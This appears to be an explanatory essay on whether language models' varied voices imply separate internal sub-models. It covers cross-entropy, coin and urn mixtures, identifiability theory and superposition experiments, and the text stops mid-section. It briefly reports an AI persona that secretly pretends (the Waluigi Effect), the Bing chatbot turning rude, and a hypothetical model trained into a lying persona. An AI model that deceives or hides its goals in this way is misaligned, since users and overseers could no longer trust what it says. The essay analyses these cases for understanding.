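# Why a mixture-shaped output distribution need not imply separate internal sub-models

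## The inference from varied outputs to several agents inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on the writing of a very large number of people, and it can then continue a legal brief, a forum quarrel or a small child's letter in a fitting voice. Some readers conclude from this range that the network contains many characters, or agents, which each have their own machinery and compete to produce the next word. The range of voices is easy to confirm from the model's output, but the output cannot show whether each voice has separate machinery inside the network.

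### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pre-training, the longest phase of training for most models, the network receives the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) to make the token that actually came next more probable. A short sentence yields several such predictions. *Simulators*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus, gives the example "The answer is a question", where the network has to predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. A network that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. To make it write, software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

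Pre-training lowers the cross-entropy. If p(x) is the share of cases in which token x really comes next, and q(x) is the probability the model gives it, the cross-entropy is −Σ p(x) ln q(x), measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Suppose that 70% of writers continue a certain passage with A and 30% with B. A model that predicts this true split has a cross-entropy of 0.61 nats per token, the lowest possible. A model that predicts 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B has a cross-entropy of 1.39, nearly all of it from the cases where the writer chose B, each of which adds a loss of 4.6 nats before averaging. Cutting B's probability by another factor of ten raises the cross-entropy by nearly 0.7 nats, and cutting it to zero makes the cross-entropy infinite. People call cross-entropy training mass-covering because it pushes a model to give probability to every kind of continuation in the data,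 including the minority kinds.

Cross-entropy is the entropy of the data (0.61 nats here), which no model can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when q equals p. Kang (2026), in the Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, uses this to argue that a base model approaches the real distribution of human continuations in an idealised limit, with representative data and fully converged training. Real models do not reach that limit. The loss also does not depend on how a network computes q, so two networks that make the same predictions get the same loss, whatever their internal structure.

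### Mixtures and latent variables

A mixture distribution is one that can be written as a weighted sum of other distributions, its components. Say the passage above comes from a collection of diaries, 70% of them by adults, who all continue with A, and 30% by children, who all continue with B. The overall split is then 0.7 times the adults' distribution plus 0.3 times the children's. The kind of writer is a latent variable: it affects the text, but nobody observes it directly. Kang writes the general case, for a next utterance u in a context c, as

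p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z stands for the state of the speaker, including identity, beliefs, desires and communicative intentions. With a finite list of kinds of writer the integral becomes an ordinary sum.

The weights p(z | c) change as the text continues. Suppose the diary entry so far contains a misspelling that appears in 20% of the children's entries and 1% of the adults'. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a child is writing is now 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01), or about 0.90. The best prediction for B jumps from 0.30 to 0.90 because of one word. To a reader, it looks as if a different character has taken over. Any predictor with a low loss on these diaries has to make that jump, whatever mechanism it uses.

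### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer turns the token at each position into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream.

The layers have two main kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, reads some information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. In the diary example, a head could carry evidence of the misspelling forward to the position where the model chooses between A and B. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position alone. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function, multiply by another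 matrix, and add the result to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

A model uses the same weights for every document, but its activations differ from text to text, so parts of it could still specialise. Some activations in an MLP layer could stay near zero on legal prose and grow large on children's letters. A network could in principle use one group of activations for lawyers and another for children, though the architecture does not require this.

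### Where the inference fails

Spelled out, the reasoning from many voices to many agents runs like this:

1. Many kinds of writer produced the training text.
2. Cross-entropy on that text is lowest when a model covers the continuations of all of them, in proportion.
3. So the output of a well-trained model is approximately a mixture, with a component for each kind of writer.
4. **So the network has a part for each component. (This step fails.)**
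5. These parts are agents, which run side by side and compete over the next token.

Premise 3 is a fair approximation for base models, but it fits chat assistants less well because developers follow pre-training with post-training, in which they adjust the model towards helpful answers in dialogue. Kang describes the reinforcement learning in post-training as mode-seeking, meaning it concentrates probability on a narrower set of assistant-like replies.

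Premise 3 describes the numbers the network outputs, while step 4 describes how the network computes them. A single computation that takes an estimate of the writer as one of its inputs can produce exactly the same numbers as separate sub-models would. Similarly, a shop's website that shows prices in thirty currencies may store thirty price lists, or one price list and a table of exchange rates, and a customer couldn't tell which from the prices. A given network might still have a part for each kind of writer, but showing this would require finding those parts inside the network.

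Step 5 combines claims that need separate support. Parts are separate if each has its own parameters and intermediate states, so that an engineer could alter one without changing the others' predictions. They run at the same time if several compute a prediction for the same token. They compete if activity in one reduces the influence of another through some mechanism in the network.

A network can have separate parts that don't run at the same time or compete. It could switch one part off whenever the other is on, or run both and average their predictions with weights already fixed by another part. Representing several possibilities at once doesn't require several parts either, since one residual-stream vector can encode "90% child, 10% adult" as a position along a single direction. Output tokens do compete in a sort of way, because softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so whatever A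 gains, the other tokens lose. But this means very little, since probabilities computed from a simple table of word-pair counts have the same property.

Even if a model contains separate sub-models, they need not be agents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and behaving so as to bring about the preferred states. A part of a network that predicted tide tables could be completely separate from the rest and do none of these things.

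### Three hypotheses about the internals

Three hypotheses about the machinery fit a mixture-shaped output. They differ in what should happen when a researcher reaches in and changes something.

If the model contains separate sub-models, the network computes a weighted sum Σ w_k(c) f_k(c), where each f_k is the prediction for one kind of writer and has its own parameters and intermediate states. Deleting the child's f_k would then leave the adult's predictions unchanged.

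In a shared conditioned mechanism, the network computes g(c, ẑ), where c is the context, ẑ is an internal estimate of who is writing, and g is the same computation for every writer. Overwriting ẑ from "child" to "adult" changes the voice, whereas damaging g degrades every voice.

In a model with gated modules, a shared trunk processes the text, and a gate then passes the result to one or a few partly specialised parts. For example, the trunk might handle grammar while one module handles children's spelling. Damage to that module would badly impair the model's imitation of children's writing but affect its other voices little or not at all. This mixed case ranges from a network that is almost all trunk to one that is nearly a bundle of sub-models. Some transformers, called mixture-of-experts models, have gates by design. A small router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks ("experts").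 However, nothing in that design ties an expert to a kind of writer, and the word "mixture" is no evidence that it does.

### Accounts of the outputs

Much of the writing that people cite for "many characters inside the model" makes claims only about outputs. The clearest case is Kang's dissertation, which calls base models Human–Language Mixture Models and describes a "mixture of voices". Out of context, that phrase could pass for a description of the model's internals, but Kang expressly declines to claim that transformers explicitly model the probability of each speaker state given the text. Kang claims that their internal representations "behave as if they track the latent state of the speaker". The experiments also measure only outputs. Across seven model families and five collections of conversation, Kang compares what base and instruction-tuned models produce with what people wrote,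 and finds the base models closer. All three hypotheses about the internals predict that result equally well.

*Simulators* separates the simulator (the trained rule for continuing text) from the simulacra, the characters and things that appear in text when the rule runs. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern rocks as well as people with opposite aims. Characters can come and go as the scene changes, and several can share a scene, but "none of these simulacra are the algorithm itself". Janus intends the simulator category to hold regardless of architecture, so it cannot be a theory of circuits. The simulation is the process of sampling one token after another, with the text as its state. This does not imply that the network runs a small world internally each time it computes a token.

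One argument in the post does bear on the machinery, though. Janus finds it inadequate to say that a model holds a distribution of agents from which the prompt selects one. Most prompts that produce coherent text never occurred in the training data. People can combine familiar pieces of language into a practically unlimited number of new descriptions, and a model can continue a story about a person nobody has described before. A model with a ready-made part for every possible character would need an impossible number of parts. This is a good reason to doubt the crudest form of the sub-model hypothesis, but a network could still contain a few dozen sub-models for broad types of writer and blend their outputs.

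Nardo's 2023 post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* uses much stronger language. It describes a model's output as a "superposition of simulations" and says that "the LLM is simulating every process consistent with the prompt", each with a weight that the prompt updates in a roughly Bayesian way. In Nardo's example, a prompt has made a chatbot hostile to croissants. The prompt fits both a character who sincerely hates croissants and one who secretly loves them and is pretending. Hostile remarks are consistent with both characters, but a single confession of love rules out the sincere hater. Nardo therefore conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the pretender, and cites as evidence published transcripts in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not turn polite again.

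The argument makes sense as an account of conditional probabilities, though it is thinly supported. It doesn't require characters running in parallel, and Nardo says that it makes no difference whether readers take the "existence" of the simulated characters literally. Only one sentence sounds like a description of a mechanism, and it is a slip, or at least describes a different model. Nardo writes that the logits will be a linear interpolation of the characters' logits, but averaging logits does not give a mixture. Suppose the two characters have equal weight, and the pretender confesses with probability 0.5 and the sincere hater with probability 0.0001. A true mixture gives a confession probability of about 0.25. Averaging the logits gives about 0.01, because the sincere hater's logit is so low. The collapse argument depends on a true mixture, because its premise is that whatever is likely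 for one character stays somewhat likely for the chatbot.

### Accounts of the machinery

*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario published in 2025, describes a pre-trained network whose internal circuitry "flexibly role-plays as arbitrary authors". A longer passage on alignment, which a reader later pasted into the comments on the post by Marks and colleagues, describes one "author simulator" and additional circuitry that selects which author properties to feed it. According to the passage, training the model to be a helpful assistant hard-codes some of those inputs. This is almost exactly the shared conditioned mechanism, with some of the conditioning fixed by training. The scenario presents this account as an assumption about how such networks probably work, and does not support it with experiments on a network.

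The persona selection model, from Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, concerns both a network's behaviour and its internal workings. Its core claim is that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how an AI product behaves. One can test most of this through behaviour, by asking what sort of character would give a certain answer and checking whether training on such answers makes the Assistant more like that character. Marks and colleagues also cite internal evidence, notably that directions in the network's activity that represent character traits exist before post-training and still steer behaviour after it.

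The post leaves open whether the Assistant persona is the only source of agency in the system. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the network has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. At the other is the operating-system view, in which the network is a neutral engine and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. The post illustrates this second view with an engine containing "persona submodules" that hold the logic for simulating characters, but it doesn't specify whether each persona has its own module or all personas share a common facility. Between the two ends is the router view, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism that picks which persona to enact. This is close to gated modules, although a router could equally well work by changing the input to one shared mechanism.

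An invented case in their appendix shows how little we can infer from behaviour alone. Developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model has learned two personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training might produce an Alice who lies, or a model that switches to Bob, who is telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. The denials could be word for word the same in both cases.

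The observations on real models are only suggestive, as the researchers say. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a code file, much as a base model might. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in another test. The researchers wrote a user message that offered two tasks, with a coin flip to decide between them, and stopped the message just before the result. One task was a dice problem, which the model prefers, and the other was a plan for poisoning a city's water, which it strongly disprefers. The model continued with the side that meant the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other side 1%. The preference held across 50 variants, while the base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two sides about even odds.

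So the Assistant's preferences had carried over into the user's text. This fits poorly with a strict sub-model picture in which post-training changed the Assistant's part and left the user's part alone. It would be expected if both voices used the same machinery. But post-training can change any weight in the network, so it may have altered two separate parts in the same direction. Marks and colleagues list other interpretations, including that the network now predicts stories in which events go the Assistant's way.

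## How different mechanisms produce the same distribution

A bag holds two bent coins. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone picks a coin at random, doesn't say which, and tosses it repeatedly. Before each toss, a predictor gives the probability of heads. The tosses follow a mixture distribution with two components, and the problem is small enough that we can build several predictors for it and compare their parts.

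### Two coins and three machines

The 0.8 coin is four times as likely as the 0.2 coin to produce a head, and a quarter as likely to produce a tail. The odds start even, so after h heads and t tails the odds on the 0.8 coin are 4^(h−t) to 1. If d stands for h − t, the posterior weight on the 0.8 coin (its probability in light of the tosses so far) is

w = 4^d / (1 + 4^d)

The next toss is a head with probability 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6w. After two heads, the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the coin with the 0.8 chance of heads, so w is 16/17 and the probability of another head is 0.765. Three heads and one tail give the same probability, because it depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

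Here are three machines that compute this for any sequence of up to ten tosses.

The first mechanism contains two coin models. One always predicts heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Each model also has a score, the product of the probabilities it assigned to the observed tosses. After two heads, the scores are 0.64 and 0.04. A weighting step divides each score by their sum to get weights of 16/17 and 1/17, then uses those weights to average the two predictions.

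The second has a single counter, which goes up by one for a head and down by one for a tail. A formula turns the count d into a prediction:

0.5 + 0.3 × (4^d − 1) / (4^d + 1)

This is 0.2 + 0.6w rearranged. No part of the machine belongs to one coin or the other.

The third is a lookup table that lists all 2,047 sequences of ten or fewer tosses, including the empty one, with a probability for each. It contains only 21 different probabilities, because d ranges from −10 to 10.

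The three machines assign the same probability to every sequence of tosses they accept. A tester therefore couldn't tell them apart by feeding in tosses or by letting them generate their own, however many times the test was repeated. Yet the first machine is a set of sub-models and the second is a shared conditioned mechanism.

### Editing the machines

The differences appear when an engineer opens the machines and changes one number in each. Here is the probability of heads after three different sequences (H for heads, T for tails):

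| Machine and edit | After HH | After HHHT | After TT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, unedited | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.235 |
| Two coin models, with the 0.2 coin's prediction reset to 0.5 | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.518 |
| One counter, with the 0.3 in the formula reset to 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.412 |
| Lookup table, with the entry for HH reset to 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.765 | 0.235 |

In the two-model machine, the damage mainly affects sequences that look like they came from the 0.2 coin. Similar damage to the counter machine's formula worsens predictions equally in both directions. In the table, it affects only one sequence and leaves others with the same d unchanged.

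Some edits don't distinguish the two machines. If the engineer overwrote the counter's 2 with −2 after two heads, the machine would give heads a probability of 0.235 and continue as if it had seen two tails. Swapping the first machine's two scores, 0.64 and 0.04, has exactly the same effect. Both machines, unlike the table, keep a running estimate of which coin is being flipped, and overwriting that estimate can't show whether it feeds two models or one formula.

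How the counter machine does its arithmetic also affects what happens when one of its numbers is changed. Suppose it computed w first and then 0.2 + 0.6w, with the 0.6 stored as a single number. Cutting the 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce the prediction after two heads from 0.765 to 0.482, but after two tails only from 0.235 to 0.218. Resetting the 0.8 coin's prediction to 0.5 in the two-model machine would give the same results. A machine with one counter and one formula can therefore contain a number that matters mostly for one coin, so even in a machine this simple, a shared mechanism is not sharply distinct from separate parts.

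### Infinitely many coins, or none

Now let the coin's bias θ be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. This is a mixture with infinitely many components. After h heads in n tosses, with t = n − h tails, the probability of another head is

∫ θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^t dθ / ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dθ = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. After two heads it gives 3/4. A predictor needs only two counts and a division to get this exactly right. It could not possibly have a separate part for each component.

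A Pólya urn follows the same rule without any coin. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Each time, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with a new ball of the same colour. After h white draws out of n, the urn holds h + 1 white balls among n + 2, so the next draw is white with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). Because every step matches Laplace's rule, every sequence of draws has the same probability as the corresponding sequence of coin flips. White, white, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. White, black, white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12.

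The urn starts with the same two balls every time and has no hidden bias. An early run of white makes later white draws more likely because it adds white balls to the urn. An early run of heads leaves the coin unchanged and only gives the observer information about a bias that was there from the start.

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti explains the match. A sequence of random outcomes is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes never changes their probability. De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails is a mixture of coins, meaning that picking a bias at random from some distribution and then tossing a coin with that bias independently gives the same probabilities. For this urn, the bias corresponds to the limit that the share of white balls approaches as the draws go on, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees a description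 in terms of components even when the process starts with none, as it does here, where the draws themselves produce the limit.

The theorem can fail for sequences that cannot continue indefinitely. For example, if someone draws both balls without replacement from an urn with one white and one black ball, the two possible orders are equally likely, but any mixture of coins that produces both orders will sometimes also produce two whites or two blacks. Text is not exchangeable, because word order matters, so describing it as a mixture requires components much more complex than coins.

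### Accident-prone workers and contagion

This problem arose in practice when Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, asked whether accident records from munitions factories could show that some workers were especially accident-prone. They considered that an accident might change a worker's later risk, or that workers might differ from the start, each with a constant risk. They expected both to play a part in reality.

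Greenwood and Yule's records covered women who worked on 6-inch shells for five weeks, of whom 447 had no accident and 26 had three or more. If every worker had faced the same constant risk, the counts would have followed a Poisson distribution, with about 406 women having no accident and 8 having three or more. Greenwood and Yule then let the risk vary between workers, following a skewed curve now called a gamma distribution. This mixture predicted much closer counts of 442 and 21. They also solved the case in which each accident changes the chance of the next, but the general formulas were too laborious for everyday use.

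The better fit doesn't prove that the workers really differed, as the mathematician Feller explains in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications* (1949). In a continuous-time version of Pólya's urn, each accident makes another more likely, and the resulting counts have exactly the distribution that Greenwood and Yule derived from fixed differences between workers. Feller had already pointed out the match in 1943, according to the review *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016). Feller also gives the example of football. Goals per game look as though each goal made the next more likely, but the same pattern would appear if every team had a constant scoring rate and some teams were better than others. Feller thought that a combination of the two mechanisms was usually nearest the truth.

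More detailed records couldn't distinguish the two processes, because both give the same probabilities for a worker's whole history, including the date of every accident. An intervention could. Suppose the factory fits a guard that prevents some workers' first accidents, and later removes it. If each accident makes another more likely, the protected workers should then have a lower risk than they would have had without the guard. If each worker's risk was fixed from the start, the guard should have no effect on accidents after its removal. Similarly, changing a number inside the coin machines reveals differences between them that don't appear in their predictions.

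### What longer sequences can identify

A single next-token distribution is the least informative case, because any number of components could produce it. In the diary example, 70% of writers continued a passage with A and 30% with B because all the adults chose A and all the children chose B. The same split would result if half the writers chose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, or if every writer chose it with probability 0.7.

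A sequence of predictions carries more information than a single prediction. Someone who knows that a coin's bias is 0.75 and someone who started with a uniform prior over the bias and has seen two heads should both give heads a probability of 0.75. If the next toss is a tail, the first person stays at 0.75 and the second drops to 0.60. Statisticians call a mixture identifiable if the exact distribution of the observations determines the components and their weights, apart from their order.

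Whether a mixture is identifiable depends on which components the statistician allows. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that every finite mixture of normal distributions (bell curves) is identifiable, although mixtures of normal distributions in general are not. For coins, identifiability also depends on the number of tosses. The probabilities of n-toss sequences depend on the distribution of biases only through the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^n. Two equally likely coins with biases of about 0.789 and 0.211 have the same first three averages as the uniform prior, so they match Laplace's rule on every sequence of up to three tosses. At four tosses the probabilities differ slightly, with four heads in a row having probability 0.194 under the two coins and 0.200 under the uniform prior. The difference is larger after ten heads in a row, when the two coins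 give the next toss a 0.79 probability of heads and Laplace's rule gives it 0.92.

*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that 2m − 1 observations per group are enough to identify any mixture of m components, provided each group is known to come from a single component. For two coins, three tosses per group are enough. This is consistent with the example above, because the theorem compares a mixture only with others that have the same number of components or fewer, and the uniform prior has infinitely many.

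Observing many different features helps even more. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) studies populations that fall into r hidden classes. In the simplest case, the features are yes-or-no and independent of each other within each class. Two features do not give a unique answer, but 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 features do (the brackets mean rounding up), except in a set of special cases with zero volume. For 1,000 classes, 21 features are enough. When the class can change from one observation to the next, as in a hidden Markov model, 2r − 1 consecutive observations are enough, again with rare exceptions.

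Applying this to text takes some care, because Allman and colleagues assume that the number of classes is known. Nobody knows how many kinds of writer there are, or whether writers divide into kinds at all. Neighbouring words also depend on each other even when the writer is fixed. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, drop the assumption that the latent variable has a simple distribution. They find that exact identifiability then fails almost everywhere, but that the remaining ambiguity shrinks faster than any power of the number of observed variables. Therefore, long texts might well determine the latent structure quite closely, at least where the model's assumptions are roughly right.

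However, that structure is a property of the data. Suppose a statistician collects many ten-toss sequences from the counter machine. Assuming each sequence comes from one of two coins, the statistician can work out that the biases are 0.8 and 0.2 and that each coin accounts for half the sequences. The analysis is sound, but it would give the same answer for the machine with two coin models, even though the counter machine has only one counter and one formula.

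### Prediction as Bayesian inference

Minimising cross-entropy rewards a predictor for matching its data, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show what this means when the data have many hidden sources. Each training sequence x comes from a hidden source θ, which has prior probability P(θ). A predictor that gives the sequence probability π(x) incurs a loss of −log π(x). Its average loss is

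Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log π(x)] = −Σ_x P(x) log π(x)

where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ) is the mixture of all the sources. The separate sources have dropped out of the right-hand side, which is the ordinary cross-entropy and is lowest when π(x) equals P(x). All three coin machines reach this minimum.

The mixture's weights shift with the evidence, as in the diary example, and not being given the source at the start adds little loss. Over a whole sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor given the true source by at most −ln P(θ). With two equally likely coins, this bound is 0.69 nats, regardless of the number of tosses.

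Kang assumes full convergence, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) adds the condition that the network must be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian predictor.

The theory constrains a predictor's internals, but not enough to establish that it contains separate sub-models. Ortega and colleagues describe a trained predictor's memory as a "state-machine of sufficient statistics". A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future, and for the two coins d is enough. Any perfect predictor must distinguish pasts that require different predictions, so it must have access to the information in d in some form. The counter stores d directly, the first machine stores it in the ratio of two scores, and the lookup table recovers it from the full list of tosses. Ortega and colleagues also say that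 a trained system behaves "as if" it had a probabilistic model, and that it can do so without explicitly carrying out the Bayesian calculation.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, apply this reasoning to how language models learn from examples in a prompt. Given a few worked examples, a model such as GPT-3 can often do the same task on a new input without any change to its weights. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model infers a latent concept that the examples share. Pre-training encourages such inference because documents tend to stay coherent over long stretches, so working out what a document is about helps to predict the rest of it. On a small synthetic dataset, transformers learned from examples in this way, and so did LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running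 memory. This result fits their explanation, which depends on what a predictor has to infer rather than how it is built.

Tests on large language models show that the Bayesian account is a decent approximation but not an exact one. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models started with poor priors about coins and tended to ignore a bias stated in the prompt. Once the prompt included example flips, their predictions changed consistently with Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (2026) reports larger errors. Its coin test uses a uniform prior, so the right answers follow Laplace's rule, and it runs for 100 flips at biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models frequently went much too far towards 0 or 1.

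Even perfect scores would not show how a model tracks the coin. *BayesBench* notes that the probability of the next head gives only the average of a model's beliefs about the bias, which is not enough to recover the full range of biases it considers possible. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the outputs of large models as the result of inference over latent concepts. A network could do that inference with a separate part for each concept or with one calculation that covers them all.

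### Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

A mixture averages probabilities, but a transformer has no simple way to do that, because it applies the output softmax only once, after its parts have added their outputs. If two sub-models each wrote their prediction directly into the residual stream, the network would add their logits, apart from some rescaling before the output.

If one sub-model gives the tokens in a three-token vocabulary the probabilities (0.59, 0.40, 0.01) and another gives them (0.01, 0.40, 0.59), their equal-weight mixture is (0.30, 0.40, 0.30). Averaging the logits instead means taking the geometric mean of each token's two probabilities, then rescaling so that the results sum to 1. The geometric means are about 0.077, 0.40 and 0.077, which rescale to about (0.14, 0.72, 0.14). Adding the logits without halving them gives a more extreme distribution, about (0.03,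 0.93, 0.03).

The middle token wins easily even though neither sub-model ranks it first. A probability of 0.01 from either sub-model works almost like a veto, as in Nardo's croissant example. If text came in equal amounts from two sources with these distributions, averaging the logits would also give a higher training loss, with a cross-entropy of about 1.32 nats against 1.09 for the mixture.

The gap between the methods can be smaller. For the two coins after two heads, a weighted average of the logits gives 0.773 instead of 0.765. When the context makes the source almost certain, one weight is close to 1 and the two methods nearly agree. They differ most when the source is uncertain and the components favour different tokens.

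A transformer made of separate sub-models would therefore need another step to combine them. For each token, it would have to compute the logarithm of the weighted sum of the sub-models' probabilities, or a good approximation of it, which later MLP layers could in principle do. A shared conditioned mechanism has to produce the same final logits, but it could compute them directly from its estimate of the source without first computing each component's prediction. Experiments on trained networks are needed to determine which arrangement training produces.

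## Experiments on small networks with known data sources

A researcher who generates the training data knows exactly which components it has, and can compare a network's internals with those components. But the networks in these experiments are small, ranging from a two-layer transformer to image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters, and nearly all of them learn from images, coin flips or invented symbols rather than ordinary text.

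### Networks that contain sub-models by design

Some networks contain sub-models by design. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers that take two or three images at once and predict a label for each. The images in a group are unrelated during training, so using features of one image to label another does not improve accuracy. At test time, the researchers put the same image in every slot and averaged the predicted probabilities. The output is a mixture distribution with equal weights, and a separate sub-model computes each component.

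Nothing in the network's architecture separates these subnetworks. The network differs from an ordinary classifier only in its input and output layers, and these changes add 0.03% to the parameter count. Havasi and colleagues tested whether the subnetworks had separated anyway by measuring how much each internal value varied with each of the input images. Almost every value varied with only one image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging three predictions raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.0%.

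Giving a network several outputs does not by itself produce several sub-models. When the researchers gave a network three sets of outputs but only one image, its three predictions were nearly identical on every test image, and it was no more accurate than an ordinary classifier. Sub-models also need not line up with components of the training data. In the version that did form separate subnetworks, all three learned the same task from the same photographs.

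Separate parts can even use the same neurons. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored many models in a single set of parameters and could still retrieve each one. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post by Bushnaq and Mendel, gives a mathematical recipe for packing many small networks into a large one that has fewer neurons than they have in total. The recipe copies each small network's neurons onto several neurons of the large network, and averages over the copies to recover the right value. This works if only a few of the small networks are active at once. The original calculation underestimated how fast errors grow from layer to layer, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it. In the corrected version, the number of small networks that fit is at most about

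D² / (z²d²)

ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the number of neurons per layer in the large network, d is the number per layer in each small one, and z is how many small networks are active at the same time.

*Rotations in Superposition* reports a test with weights set by hand. Each small network has four neurons per layer and, when switched on, rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer. The large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and holds 557 of these small networks, which would need 2,228 neurons per layer if they shared none. Each neuron of a small network is spread across six neurons of the large one, so the average neuron in the large network is used by about 13 small networks.

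Deleting one neuron in the large network would slightly damage all 13 or so small networks, even though they don't share a mechanism. In this kind of construction, the large network's weight matrix is a sum with one term for each small network, so an engineer who knew the terms could subtract one and leave the others intact. (Trying to recover such terms from trained weights is called parameter decomposition.) Overlapping neurons are therefore no evidence against separate sub-models.

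Keeping the small networks independent takes a lot of capacity, though. The formula would allow up to 62,500 of them in the ideal case, but with only 557, errors already built up quickly. The average small network beat a trivial guess for the first three of five rotations, or the first four when no other was active. Better error correction might help. The z² in the formula also counts against the idea of many characters competing over every token, because going from one active sub-model to ten cuts the guaranteed capacity by a factor of 100. A network packed this way can hold many sub-models only if nearly all of them are inactive.

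### Hidden Markov models and belief states

Ordinary next-token training doesn't force a network to keep its data sources separate. To find out what this training produces, researchers have trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. One example emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the three positions in the cycle.

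An observer who joins this sequence at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign probability 2/3 to its being the fixed 1 and 1/3 to its being the random bit. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random bit, because a 0 always comes after the random bit. The observer then knows that the next symbol is a 0.

The observer's list of probabilities for the hidden states is a belief state, and it is a sufficient statistic of the tokens so far. If η is the belief state, written as a row of numbers, then after token x it becomes

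η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x. The formula is Bayes' rule in matrix form.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these belief states inside trained transformers. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the correct belief states, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. A map fitted to belief states shuffled among the inputs sent every point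 to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting method does not produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

A second process emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. Some of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). So the network represents distinctions that its next-token predictions don't show. The full set of belief states could be read only from all the layers together. A different researcher had already set a transformer's weights by hand to solve this task perfectly without a linear belief state, so the network didn't have to store the states linearly.

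Each of these networks learned from a single source. Shai, Marzen and colleagues also note that they found the belief states but did not directly test whether the network uses them in Bayesian updates.

### A mixture as one larger process

The same paper suggests treating different users in a language model's training data as disconnected parts of one big process. This works for any mixture of hidden Markov models. Suppose sources A and B have three hidden states each, and every document comes entirely from one source. Put all six states in a single list. For each token x, the larger process has the matrix

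T(x) = [ A(x)  0 ; 0  B(x) ]

where the semicolon separates the top three rows from the bottom three. Mathematicians call such a matrix block-diagonal. The zeros are there because a document never moves from one source to the other.

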